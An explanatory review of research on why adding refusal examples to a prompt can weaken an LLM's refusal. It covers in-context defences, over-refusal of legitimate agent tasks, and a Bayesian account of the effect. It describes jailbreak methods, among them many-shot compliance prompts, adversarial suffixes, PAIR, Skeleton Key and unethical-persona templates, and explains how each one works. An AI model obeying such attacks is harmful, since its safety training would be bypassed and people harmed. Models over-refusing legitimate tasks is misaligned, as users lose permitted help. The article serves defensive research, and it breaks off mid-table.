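# Why adding more refusal examples to a prompt can weaken refusal

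## How examples in a prompt change what a model does

Developers sometimes add examples of an assistant declining harmful requests to a large language model's prompt so that the model will refuse more reliably. The first few examples often help, but adding more can sometimes weaken refusal. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) gave twenty such examples to seven models. Five of the models became safer, but Qwen3-30B went from handling 63% of a set of harmful tasks safely to 22%.

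### Learning from the prompt

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes how probable each possible next token is, given the text so far, and chooses one. It computes these probabilities using its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training that don't change when it answers a question. The prompt is all the text before the answer.

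The prompt can still change what the model does. A capable model given the lines "sea: mer", "bread: pain" and "dog: chien", followed by "house:", will almost certainly continue with "maison", although no instruction mentions French or translation. This is in-context learning, a change in behaviour that comes from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) represents such a prompt as a list, [x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x_new]. Each x is a request, each y is the response to it, and the model has to supply the response to x_new. Each pair is one example, also called a "demonstration" or "shot", and a prompt with n examples is an n-shot prompt.

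On ordinary tasks, more examples tend to help, but with diminishing gains. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that the model scored 64.3% on a set of trivia questions with no examples, 68.0% with one, and 71.2% with as many as fit in its context window (the amount of text it can take in). The first example added 3.7 points, and all the others together added 3.2. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories of language models, still lists the mechanism by which examples help as an open question, which is partly why there are several competing explanations for the effect of refusal examples.

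A refusal example pairs a harmful request with a refusal. A harmful-compliance example pairs an equally harmful request with an answer to it, and a benign example pairs an ordinary request with a helpful answer. Attackers fill long prompts with harmful-compliance examples to weaken a model's tendency to refuse, a technique called many-shot jailbreaking.

### Where refusal comes from

A model that has only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict large amounts of text, will continue a harmful request much as it would any other text. It learns to refuse such requests in post-training, which also trains it to follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make good example responses to requests more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring responses more probable.

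*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI does this. To make fine-tuning data, the developers attach a written safety policy to a request, collect a reasoning model's answer, and discard answers that a judge model rates as unsafe. They then remove the policy and train on the original request with the reasoning and answer, so that the model learns to apply the policy without having it in the prompt.

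OpenAI trained its earlier models either to comply fully or to refuse outright. For GPT-5, it changed the score used in reinforcement learning to r = h × s, where h is helpfulness and s is safety, each between 0 and 1. A plainly dangerous answer has s = 0, so it scores 0 however helpful it is. A curt refusal might have s = 1 and h = 0.2 and so score 0.2, while a general answer that leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.7. The best-scoring response to a borderline request is therefore often not a refusal, and a developer who fills the prompt with flat refusals is asking for narrower behavior than the training rewarded.

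Post-training also limits how much examples can help. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 520 harmful requests with no attack and no defence. The share of safe responses ranged from 54.8% for DeepSeek-7B-Chat to 100% for Qwen-7B-Chat. Refusal examples cannot raise Qwen-7B-Chat's rate, but they could lower it.

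### A refusal example and where it can sit

An in-context defence places example requests, each paired with a refusal, ahead of a user's real question. A one-shot defence uses a single pair, such as the request "How can I read my flatmate's messages without her noticing?" and the response "I can't help with that. Reading someone's private messages without permission invades her privacy." Wei and colleagues, who named the method, gave a model harmful requests with no attack attached, saved its refusals, and placed one or two of the resulting pairs ahead of each new request. The examples need not resemble the new request, because they are meant to change the model's behaviour in general. The method is attractive because it requires no retraining, and the extra text added at most about 2% to computing time in Wei and colleagues' tests.

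A chat model's prompt has labelled parts. The system prompt comes before the conversation and holds the developer's instructions. User turns hold what the person types, and assistant turns hold the model's replies. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) explain in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that post-training leads a model to treat system text as authoritative, and that the assistant text in its training data usually shows the conduct the developers want.

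A developer can quote refusal examples in the system prompt or write them as invented earlier turns, so that the assistant appears to have already declined several requests. Sun and colleagues used earlier turns. When an attacker has already filled a conversation with examples of harmful compliance, Wei and colleagues suggest adding the refusal examples after that conversation. A developer can also put them at the end of the user's message, after the request.

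Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, placed the same block of five examples at the start or end of either the system prompt or the user message. For one small model sorting news stories, moving the block changed up to 45.5% of its answers. This result is a reason to record where examples are placed, but it is little evidence of how much placement matters for safety, because none of the tasks involved refusal.

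### Measures that can disagree

The simplest measure is the refusal rate, the share of responses that decline the request. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) gives a common formula, which divides the number of responses containing a refusal keyword by the number of requests. A higher rate is better on harmful requests and worse on harmless ones.

Keyword matching is an imprecise way to count refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a standard list of 31 phrases with human verdicts on 200 responses, and the list missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined in indirect language. Adding twenty examples that all open with "I can't help with that" may therefore just make a model use the listed phrases more often, which would raise the measured refusal rate even if the model refused no more requests than before.

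The safety rate is the share of harmful requests that a judge, usually another language model, finds the model handled safely, whether or not it refused in words. A general answer without the dangerous details counts as safe but not as a refusal. Conversely, in tests by Wang and colleagues, a reasoning version of the model Pangu-Embedded-7B refused 86.2% of harmful requests but scored only 75.0% for safety, so at least 11% of its responses counted as refusals but were judged unsafe. Some of these responses may have declined in the first sentence and then supplied the harmful material, while others may have been misjudged.

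Attack success rate is the share of adversarial harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Adversarial requests are worded or padded to get past a model's training. Wang and colleagues compute the rate as one minus the safety rate. Other researchers count every response without a refusal phrase as a success, which is a different quantity. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes a judge model that in effect detected the absence of a refusal, and flagged a jailbreak in 61% to 70% of cases where the request was harmless.

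An attack's measured success rate depends partly on the judge. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight judges on identical outputs. For the same 520 Llama-3 responses, one classifier gave an attack success rate of 1.9% and another gave 7.7%, compared with 5.0% from a human annotator. The first figure was low largely because the classifier missed misinformation, such as fake reviews, while the second came from a moderation tool that flagged refusals for mentioning bombs. All eight judges agreed on which of two kinds of attack worked better, but their estimates of the gap for Llama-3 ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. Changing the judge therefore probably won't reverse the direction of a large effect, but it may change the size, and a difference of three or four points between two studies may be due entirely to their judges.

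None of these figures measures over-refusal, the declining of legitimate requests, so a model that answers nothing scores perfectly on safety. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) lists several benchmarks for over-refusal, including XSTest, which contains safe requests that look risky, as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process would. Over-refusal rates must also be compared with the rate under no treatment. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* points out that a 99% refusal rate on harmless requests written in code is a serious problem if the same model refuses 10% of them in plain text, but unremarkable if it refuses 95%.

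Negative log-likelihood, by contrast, can be measured without the model generating an answer. The researcher picks a response in advance and computes −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that response. The result is usually averaged over tokens. A token with probability 0.5 contributes 0.69 and a token with probability 0.01 contributes 4.6, so a lower value means a more probable response. The measure can change long before the model's behaviour does. If the probability of a harmful opening rose from one in a million to one in ten, a model that always writes its most probable token would still never produce it as long as another opening was more probable.

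For harmful-compliance examples the movement is regular. Ackerman and Panickssery, confirming earlier work, found that the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct falls roughly as a power law in the number of examples n:

NLL(n) ≈ C · n^(−α), so that log NLL(n) ≈ log C − α · log n.

On logarithmic axes, this relationship is a straight line. The intercept, log C, measures how improbable the behaviour is at the start, and the slope, set by α, measures how quickly examples make it more probable. Each doubling of n multiplies the negative log-likelihood by the same factor, 2^(−α). Attacks with four examples generally failed on this model, and it was highly susceptible to attacks with 48, but the line has no break between those points. The measure is limited because it covers only one scripted response. A model may assign a lower probability to a particular refusal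 sentence and still refuse in other words.

### Four senses of "weaker"

The claim that extra refusal examples "weaken" refusal can mean different things, even when everyone agrees on how to measure it. Some invented safety rates show the differences.

| Sense of "weaker" | No examples | 5 examples | 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the no-example level | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Below an earlier peak | 70% | 90% | 80% |
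| No further gain | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Worse than another use of the same space | 70% | 80% | 85%, where other text of equal length gives 95% |

The practical advice differs by row. A developer whose refusal rates are 70, 60 and 50 with zero, five and twenty examples should remove the examples. If the rates are 70, 90 and 80, the developer should keep five examples and drop the other fifteen. If they are 70, 90 and 90, the last fifteen examples waste space but do no harm. In the last row, every added example helps, but something else would have helped more.

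Only the fall from an earlier peak is non-monotonic in the strict sense, because safety rises and then falls as the number of examples grows. (A fall followed by a rise would also qualify.) Showing a peak takes at least three measured points, with the middle one clearly above both ends. Sun and colleagues report the safety of Qwen3-30B on those harmful tasks only with no refusal examples and with twenty. The drop to 22% therefore puts the model far below its no-example level but leaves open whether its safety rose first.

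The middle point also has to stand out by more than chance would explain. The test had 176 tasks, so at a safety rate near 70% the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. A 41-point drop is too large to be chance, but random variation could easily produce a two-point "peak".

### Four explanations

One account is that the model uses examples as evidence to infer what kind of text it is continuing. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) puts this account into equations. A second account is that examples push the model's internal state in a particular direction. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) places this effect and the inference from evidence in one framework. Examples may instead teach the form of an answer, such as a short apology, more than the rule about when to give it.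 Or the added text may crowd out the developer's instruction, as Wang and colleagues propose for system prompts that state safety as a task.

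## What has been measured when refusal examples are added

All four accounts must fit the same few measurements. Researchers have mostly tested one, two or three refusal examples at a time, and in most of these tests the examples made models safer. The clear exceptions are models whose system prompt states safety as a task, one reasoning model that got worse under both kinds of system prompt tested, and two of the seven agents that Sun and colleagues gave twenty examples.

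### One to four examples against jailbreaks

The early evidence for in-context defence came from prompts with only one or two refusal examples. Wei and colleagues attacked open chat models, including Llama-2 and Vicuna, with adversarial suffixes, strings of near-gibberish that an attacker finds by automated search and appends to a harmful request. In the transferred version of the attack, the attacker finds a suffix using one model and uses it on another. With no examples in the prompt, this version succeeded in 21% of cases on Llama-2 and 60% on Vicuna. One refusal example cut these rates to 0% and 12%, and a second cut Vicuna's to 4%.

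Refusal did not weaken in any sense in these results. Llama-2 gained nothing from the second example, but by then it had no successful attacks left to prevent. Vicuna's results are more informative. The first example cut successful attacks by 48 points and the second by only 8, though the second still stopped two-thirds of the attacks that had been getting through. In the 2026 journal version of the paper, Wei, Wang and Li support the method with a theoretical argument that a minimal number of examples can change a model's safety. That argument concerns the first few examples and leaves open what the tenth or twentieth would do.

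An overlapping group of researchers later tried more attacks. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, gave a fixed set of refusal examples to three open models of seven or eight billion parameters and ran seven attacks on each. The examples lowered the attack success rate in 20 of the 21 pairings of model and attack. The size of the drop depended heavily on the attack. The average rate fell from 34.9% to 9.9% for transferred suffixes, but only from 33.3% to 21.5% for PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target model complies.

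The one exception was Qwen2.5-7B under Skeleton Key, an attack that asks the model to change its rules so that it answers everything and only adds a warning. The attack's success rate rose from 42.9% to 48.0%. Chen and colleagues used about 100 test prompts per attack, so the rise amounts to about five extra harmful answers and could easily be due to the choice of prompts.

The same experiment helps show whether refusal examples are worth the space they take up, because Chen and colleagues also tested a written reminder to answer responsibly, with no examples. On six of the seven attacks, the reminder's average result was within 2.5 points of the result for refusal examples. The seventh attack, ReNeLLM, hides a harmful request inside a task such as completing a piece of code. It succeeded 20.3% of the time against the examples and 30.0% against the reminder. So on these models, the examples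 were at least as good as the reminder, but usually not much better.

Chen and colleagues' method picks new examples for every request. It stores 50,000 harmful requests with refusals, adds 100 more for each newly discovered attack, and uses a search model to find the stored requests most similar to the incoming one. They varied how many of these examples went into the prompt. The attack success rate, averaged over two attacks and three models, was 55.9% with no defence, 18.5% with two examples, 17.6% with three and 16.2% with four.

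The system prompt that contains the examples also instructs the model to answer safely and ethically, and there was no run with that instruction alone. The first drop, from 55.9% to 18.5%, therefore can't be credited entirely to the two examples. Only the steps from two to four examples isolate the effect of adding examples, and those steps are small.

They are also uneven. For Qwen2.5-7B under Skeleton Key, attack success rose from 34.7% with two examples to 43.9% with three, then fell to 32.6% with four. Under ReNeLLM, attack success was lowest with three examples, both for Qwen2.5-7B (19%, 15% and 21% with two, three and four) and for Mistral-7B (19%, 12% and 15%). The evidence that the defence really peaks at three examples in these last two series is weak. With 100 prompts, the standard error is about five points at a rate of 40% and about three and a half at 15%. In another comparison,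 Chen and colleagues report 15% rather than 21% for Qwen2.5-7B in what appears to be the same four-example condition, a discrepancy as large as the supposed decline in the defence from three examples to four. They conclude that more examples improve the defence and that the exact number matters little, and the second claim is better supported than the first.

### Three examples beside a safety instruction

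A developer who adds refusal examples usually already has a system prompt, and the effect of the examples may depend on what it says. Wang and colleagues tested this with two short prompts. The role-style prompt describes the model as a safe, helpful and harmless assistant. The task-style prompt describes the model's task as giving safe answers and refusing requests that could cause harm. They tested each prompt alone and with three refusal examples, one of which involved a request for help hacking into someone's account.

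Wang and colleagues reused the 520 requests that the models had received with no attack, which come from a standard set, AdvBench. They put every request into each of six jailbreak templates, which gave 3,120 prompts per condition. Two of the templates assign the model a persona with no ethical limits, another forbids the usual refusal phrases, and another makes the model begin its answer by agreeing. A judge model, Qwen3Guard, rated the responses, and the table gives the safety rates.

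| Model | No system prompt | Role-style | Role-style + 3 refusal examples | Task-style | Task-style + 3 refusal examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 84.3% | 94.9% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6% | 98.8% | 96.9% | 93.1% | 82.4% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 86.5% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 92.7% | 92.8% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 79.0% | 94.6% | 99.1% | 96.5% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Think | 52.0% | 90.8% | 77.6% | 77.4% | 61.5% |

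Under the task-style prompt, adding the examples lowered Qwen3-8B by 10.7 points and Qwen-7B-Chat by 13.6, while Llama-2 barely changed (+0.1). Under the role-style prompt, three models gained between 2.2 and 4.5 points and Qwen3-8B lost 1.9. In its reasoning mode (last row), where it writes out a chain of thought before answering, Qwen3-8B lost 13.2 points under the role-style prompt and 15.9 under the task-style prompt.

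Wang and colleagues describe these as opposite effects, with an average of +2.2 points for the role-style prompt and −8.7 for the task-style prompt. But the first average leaves out the reasoning model and the second includes it. Over the same five models the averages are −0.9 and −8.7, and over the four without reasoning they are +2.2 and −6.9. Either way, the examples do eight or nine points worse with a task-style prompt than with a role-style one. The advice to combine refusal examples with a role-style prompt holds only for models that don't reason first, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge when they urge caution with reasoning models.

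The losses with the task-style prompt count as weakening because the safety rate falls below its no-example level. However, none of the five models becomes less safe than it was with no system prompt. A developer who added the task-style prompt and the examples together, then compared the result with an empty prompt, would see a gain of four to ten points and conclude that both were working. For Qwen-7B-Chat, the instruction alone added 17.5 points, and adding the examples removed 13.6 of them.

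Losses of ten points over 3,120 prompts are too large to be sampling noise, even though each request appears six times. A weakness of the design is that it uses only one wording of each system prompt and one set of three examples. The effect of refusal examples was also smaller when averaged over AdvBench and three other test sets, at −0.9 points for the role-style prompt and −4.0 for the task-style one, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points in both cases. Refusal examples therefore tend to do harm under a task-style prompt, but many individual results showed an improvement.

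Adding benign examples can also weaken refusal, which fits the idea that any added text can crowd out the instruction. When Wang and colleagues repeated the AdvBench test with three benign examples, such as a question about the capital of France, the task-style prompt lost an average of 6.6 points. Qwen-7B-Chat did worse with these than with refusals, losing 21.2 points, whereas Qwen3-8B gained 4.7.

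Wang and colleagues started from the finding that examples can make jailbreaks more effective. It came from *SG-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of how well safety training carries over to new kinds of prompt. For open-ended requests, the three examples in *SG-Bench* were random tasks from a general instruction dataset rather than refusals chosen for the purpose, so the results don't show whether in-context defence works. Adding these examples to a role-style prompt raised the rate of harmful responses in all ten open models tested, for example from 18.6% to 36.1% in Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, but not in the three proprietary ones. Wang and colleagues' benign examples had almost no average effect under their role-style prompt, so the two studies disagree even about ordinary examples.

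### Twenty examples in an agent's history

Sun and colleagues measured the largest effects in both directions. They studied agents, which are models that can call tools, for example to send an email or move money. They filled the agent's conversation history with harmful requests, such as an order to transfer all of the user's money to a suspicious account, and followed each request with a one-sentence apology and refusal. They considered this a very strong form of the defence because the examples resembled the requests the agent would face next. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged whether the agent carried out or tried to carry out the harmful action.

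The method worked very well on SODA, its developers' own benchmark of 400 harmful tasks in 16 simulated settings, including a bank account, an email program and a healthcare portal. With no preceding conversation, the seven models handled between 6% and 83% of these tasks safely. After twenty refusal examples, the range was 90% to 99%.

The mixed result, including Qwen3-30B's collapse, came from AgentHarm, an outside benchmark of 176 explicitly harmful tasks. The table shows each model's safety rate on AgentHarm and its over-refusal, which Sun and colleagues measured by giving the model legitimate tasks after the refusal examples.

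| Model | AgentHarm safety, 0 → 20 examples | Legitimate tasks refused: 0 examples | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% → 94% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 9.2% | 12.7% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27% → 92% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 9.2% | 9.4% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% → 73% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 63% → 22% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66% → 82% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.6% | 6.8% |
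| Gemma4-4B | 74% → 64% | 15.7% | 18.1% | 20.4% | 19.8% | 20.8% |
| Gemma4-26B | 74% → 81% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.8% |

Safety on AgentHarm rose by an average of 15 points across the seven models, but two models scored lower than they did with no examples. Gemma4-4B's ten-point decline is about two standard errors of the difference, and one such result among seven models could occur by chance. Qwen3-30B's decline is far too large to explain this way.

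The Qwen3-30B result is hard to explain because the same model, with the same kind of examples, reached at least 90% on SODA, so it can evidently learn to refuse from a history of refusals. The decline is also not common to its family, since the smaller Qwen3-4B gained 12 points on AgentHarm. Sun and colleagues suggest that the refusal pattern confuses Qwen3-30B and Gemma4-4B because the scripted refusals are unlike anything these models would write themselves. They did not test this, for instance by replacing the scripted refusals with the model's own.

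Most of the gains were modest on a third benchmark, Agent Safety Bench, which has 2,000 tasks with less obvious dangers. Gemma4-26B's score rose from 58% without examples to 60% with them. A separate run without examples scored 54%, so the 2-point gain is smaller than the 4-point difference between the two runs without examples.

AgentHarm results also provide some evidence that refusal examples can be a worse use of prompt space than other examples. Sun and colleagues compared them with twenty ordinary tasks that the agent had completed, and these tasks raised safety by an average of 23 points. The refusal examples resulted in lower safety than the ordinary tasks in four of the seven models. Two of these are the models whose safety declined. The others are Qwen3-4B, which reached 73% with refusals and 81% with ordinary tasks, and Gemma4-26B, which reached 81% and 88%. The comparison matches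 the number of tasks but not the amount of text, and a completed task with several tool calls is much longer than a one-line refusal.

The large gains may also overstate the improvement, because an agent that has stopped using its tools can't do harm with them. After twenty refusal examples, some agents were worse at using tools for legitimate purposes. Llama-3.1-8B lost 8 points on one test of tool use and 20 on another, and Qwen3.5-9B lost 13 on the first. The average losses across all seven models were smaller, at 4.3 and 2.4 points. Part of Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 35% to 94% may therefore come from using its tools less, though a loss of 20 points is too small to account for the whole gain of 59.

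### What the examples do to legitimate requests

Over-refusal is the only outcome anyone has measured while increasing the number of refusal examples in small steps. Sun and colleagues measured it at eight counts, including three, seven and fifteen. In the two Llama models, over-refusal rises quickly and then more slowly. Llama-3.1-8B goes from 0% to 9.2% over the first five examples and adds only 5.6 points over the next fifteen. None of the series seems to reverse. There are small dips, such as Qwen3-4B's fall from 3.0% at five examples to 1.6% at seven, but they don't last.

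For most of the models, then, adding more refusal examples keeps making refusal more likely, even on legitimate tasks. Qwen3-30B's over-refusal barely changes and never exceeds 0.9%, but this isn't reassuring because the model's safety collapsed on AgentHarm. Gemma4-4B shows the worst combination, because with twenty examples it refused more of the legitimate tasks and handled fewer of the AgentHarm tasks safely.

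Chen and colleagues' retrieved examples did little harm to ordinary performance. Average scores went from 64.4% to 68.0% on a programming test, from 70.3% to 69.1% on school mathematics, and stayed at 63.3% on general knowledge. These results are compatible with the over-refusal figures, because Chen and colleagues used at most four examples and a model has little reason to refuse a sum or a history question. Sun and colleagues' legitimate tasks used the same tools as their harmful ones, and Llama-3.1-8B refused 5.4% of the legitimate tasks after just three examples. A developer who tests a refusal prompt only on exam questions will probably miss such refusals.

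### How finely anyone has varied the number

Few studies vary the number of refusal examples. Wei and colleagues tested zero, one and two, and Chen and colleagues tested two, three and four. Wang and colleagues always used three and left the effect of quantity for later work, but they predict from their theory that adding examples should increase both the benefit alongside a role-style prompt and the harm alongside a task-style prompt. Sun and colleagues report over-refusal at eight different counts, but safety only at zero and twenty.

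These results can't be joined into a single curve, because the models, attacks and judges differ from study to study. There is good evidence that refusal can fall below its no-example level in particular models and prompts. The evidence so far for a true peak, where refusal rises and then falls as examples are added, consists of differences of a few prompts in Chen and colleagues' results. A small experiment could settle the question for Qwen3-30B by cutting the same refusal history to one, three, five and ten examples and following each version with the same 176 tasks.

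| Setting | Number of refusal examples | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, transferred suffixes (Wei and colleagues) | 0, 1, 2 | Safer, then level | Attack success 21%, 0%, 0% |
| Vicuna, transferred suffixes (Wei and colleagues) | 0, 1, 2 | Safer each time | Attack success 60%, 12%, 4% |
| Three models, two attacks, retrieved examples (Chen and colleagues) | 2, 3, 4 | Slightly safer on average, uneven by model | Attack success 18.5%, 17.6%, 16.2% |
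| Role-style prompt, four models without reasoning (Wang and colleagues) | 0, 3 | Safer in three, less safe in one | Average +2.2 points |
| Role-style prompt, reasoning model (Wang and colleagues) | 0, 3 | Less safe | −13.2 points |
| Task-style prompt, all five models (Wang and colleagues) | 0, 3 | Less safe in four, level in one | Average −8.7 points |
| SODA, seven agents (Sun and colleagues) | 0, 20 | Safer | Safety reaches 90–99% |
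| AgentHarm, five of the seven agents (Sun and colleagues) | 0, 20 | Safer | +7 to +65 points |
| AgentHarm, Gemma4-4B (Sun and colleagues) | 0, 20 | Less safe | −10 points |
| AgentHarm, Qwen3-30B (Sun and colleagues) | 0, 20 | Less safe | −41 points |
| Legitimate agent tasks, seven agents (Sun and colleagues) | Eight counts from 0 to 20 | More over-refusal | +0.8 to +14.8 points at 20 |

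## First explanation: examples are evidence about what kind of text this is

The Bayesian account starts from pretraining, in which a language model learns to continue many kinds of documents. A recipe and a court judgment continue differently, so to predict text well, the model has to infer from the opening lines which kind of document it is continuing. On this account, refusal examples are evidence that the text comes from a source that refuses. This explains why one or two examples can strengthen refusal so much. Whether it also explains why refusal weakens as more examples are added depends on what the harmful requests in those examples are evidence of.

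### Inference over latent concepts

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) gave the account its standard form. They suppose that every pretraining document has a latent concept, a hidden property that determines how the text proceeds. Short biographies, for instance, usually go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", a model that has inferred this concept will continue "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", even if no such list appeared in its training data.

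The inference follows Bayes' rule. Writing D for the examples in the prompt and c for a concept,

P(c | D) = P(D | c) · P(c) / Σ P(D | c′) · P(c′),

where the sum runs over all the concepts c′. P(c) is the prior, the concept's probability before the examples. P(D | c) is the likelihood, the probability of those examples if the concept is the right one. The result, P(c | D), is the posterior, the weight the concept has once the examples are in. For a new request x, the prediction is an average over concepts:

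P(refuse | x, D) = Σ P(refuse | x, c) · P(c | D, x).

If two concepts have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and lead to refusal 90% and 40% of the time, the model refuses with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80.

Each further example multiplies a concept's weight by the probability the concept gives that example. If one concept makes every example half as probable as a rival does, its weight relative to the rival halves each time, and after ten examples it has fallen by a factor of 1,024. Xie and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the concept behind the examples ends up with all the weight as the number of examples grows, so the model's best guess becomes the right one.

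The assumptions are demanding. Pretraining text must come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, simple generators that move between hidden states and emit a token at each step, and the model must have learned this mixture exactly. The concept behind the prompt must have occurred in training, and it must differ from the other concepts by enough to outweigh the oddness of a prompt that strings unrelated examples together.

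Xie and colleagues show that even when competing concepts are too similar to distinguish completely, error still falls as each example gets longer. The inputs therefore carry information beyond how they pair with outputs. In a refusal example, this means the harmful request is already evidence about what kind of text this is before the refusal appears. In some settings, the small models they trained on synthetic text did better with zero examples than with a few, so the framework doesn't guarantee that adding examples helps.

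### A safe part and a harmful part

Wei and colleagues apply the idea to refusal using only two concepts. They write the model's distribution over text as

P = λ · P_H + (1 − λ) · P_S,

where P_H produces harmful answers, P_S produces safe ones, and λ is the harmful share. Safety training makes λ small, but they argue that it is unrealistic to expect exactly zero. They score the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 1 and define the risk of a prompt as the average score of the answers to it. Their Theorem 4.5 then gives a number of refusal examples, k, that is enough to bring the risk within ε of the safe part's own risk:

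k ≥ (1/Δ) · (ln 2 + ln 1/(1 − λ) + ln 1/ε).

Δ measures how clearly an answer separates the two parts. By Assumption 4.4, the safe part's preferred refusal is more than e^Δ times as probable under the safe part as under the harmful part, and the same holds in reverse for harmful answers. For harmful-compliance examples, ln 1/λ replaces ln 1/(1 − λ) in the formula.

The proof bounds the ratio of the prompt's probability under the harmful part to its probability under the safe part. Each refusal example divides this ratio by at least e^Δ, so after k examples it is at most e^(−kΔ). By a lemma, the excess risk is at most 2/(1 − λ) times this ratio. Setting that bound equal to ε and solving for k gives the theorem.

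Suppose λ and ε are both 0.01 and Δ is 2, so that a refusal is about seven times as probable under the safe part. For refusal examples, the bracket is 0.693 + 0.010 + 4.605 = 5.308. Dividing by Δ gives 2.65, so three examples are enough. For harmful-compliance examples, the bracket is 0.693 + 4.605 + 4.605 = 9.903, which gives 4.95, so five are needed. More are needed because an aligned model starts close to the safe part and far from the harmful one. This agrees with Wei and colleagues' experiments, in which one or two refusal examples sharply reduced the success of some attacks, while raising Vicuna's attack success rate from 1% to 87% took ten harmful-compliance examples.

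However, k examples are sufficient but may be far more than necessary. With λ = 0.01, the harmful part adds at most 0.01 to the risk before the model has seen any examples. This already meets the target of ε = 0.01, so no refusal examples are needed. The figure of five harmful-compliance examples is much closer to the number needed, since an exact calculation with the same numbers also gives five in the worst case. The theorem also can't explain a later fall in refusal, because e^(−kΔ) only shrinks as k grows.

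The two-part model can also be compared with measured attack rates. If a model answers a fraction p of attacks harmfully, the log-odds of a harmful answer are ln(p/(1 − p)). Each refusal example should lower these log-odds by roughly the same amount for every attack, because Δ depends on the examples and not on the request. Against transferred suffixes, Vicuna's rates of 60%, 12% and 4% correspond to log-odds of 0.41, −1.99 and −3.18. Against PAIR, Wei and colleagues measured rates of 59%, 51% and 48%, which correspond to 0.36, 0.04 and −0.08. The first example therefore lowers the log-odds by 2.4 against transferred suffixes but by only 0.3 against PAIR.

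That fits the theory poorly, though the comparison isn't an entirely fair test of it. PAIR gets up to twenty rounds to adapt its request, so its success rate reflects the best of several attempts. The second example also helps only half as much as the first against suffixes. Either each new example adds less evidence than the last, or the first example blocked the easy attacks and left the harder ones.

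### What a harmful request gives away

The theorem depends on Assumption 4.2, that any request is equally probable under the safe and harmful parts, whatever text precedes it. Wei and colleagues justify this by saying that in a conversation the two parts differ only in their responses. Under this assumption, the requests cancel out of the ratio, so every refusal example counts only in favour of safety.

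Kinds of text differ in the requests they contain. Twenty requests in a row for help with crimes would be strange in an ordinary conversation with an assistant, but normal in a published collection of jailbreaks or in red-teaming logs, which record testers trying to make a model misbehave. In these texts, the assistant often gives in to the requests.

Without Assumption 4.2, a refusal example carries two signals. When the model weighs concept A against concept B, one example changes the log-odds in favour of A by

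ln [P(request | A) / P(request | B)] + ln [P(refusal | request, A) / P(refusal | request, B)].

The two terms can have opposite signs. Suppose A is an ordinary assistant and B is a red-team log, harmful requests are ten times as common in B, and a refusal is three times as probable in A. The request contributes −2.30 to the log-odds of A over B and the refusal contributes +1.10, so each example moves the model by 1.20 towards the red-team log, even though the assistant in it refused.

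So the account can produce a fall. A rise followed by a fall takes more. If there are two concepts and the examples are independent of one another, the log-odds after n examples are

ln [P(A) / P(B)] + n · e,

where e is the average change per example. This is a straight line in n. If A is the concept that refuses more, a positive e raises refusal with every example and a negative e lowers it with every example. Individual examples differ, so there will be small wobbles, but there can be no sustained rise that turns into a sustained fall.

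Two concepts are therefore enough to explain the largest fall on record, Qwen3-30B's on AgentHarm, because a steady decline fits its two measured points. They can't explain a case where a developer's first five examples help and the next fifteen undo the gain.

Adding a third concept does not change this by itself. If requests are equally probable under every concept, each refusal shifts weight towards the concepts that refuse more often, so the probability of refusal cannot fall, however many concepts there are. In the formula that Arora and colleagues derive for in-context learning, the predicted probability of the demonstrated behaviour also never decreases as identical examples accumulate. The probability of refusal can rise and then fall only if there is a third concept and the requests themselves are evidence about which concept applies.

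### Three concepts and a reversal

To see how the two ingredients combine, suppose the model weighs three possible sources for the text: an ordinary assistant, a strict refuser that often gets harmful requests and nearly always declines them, and red-team transcripts in which attacks work about half the time. The prior is the weight the model would give each source if it had read the new request but no examples.

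| Concept | Prior | Probability of refusing | Likelihood of each refusal example, relative to the ordinary assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Strict refuser | 0.0999 | 0.99 | 2 |
| Mixed red-team transcripts | 0.0001 | 0.50 | 2.5 |

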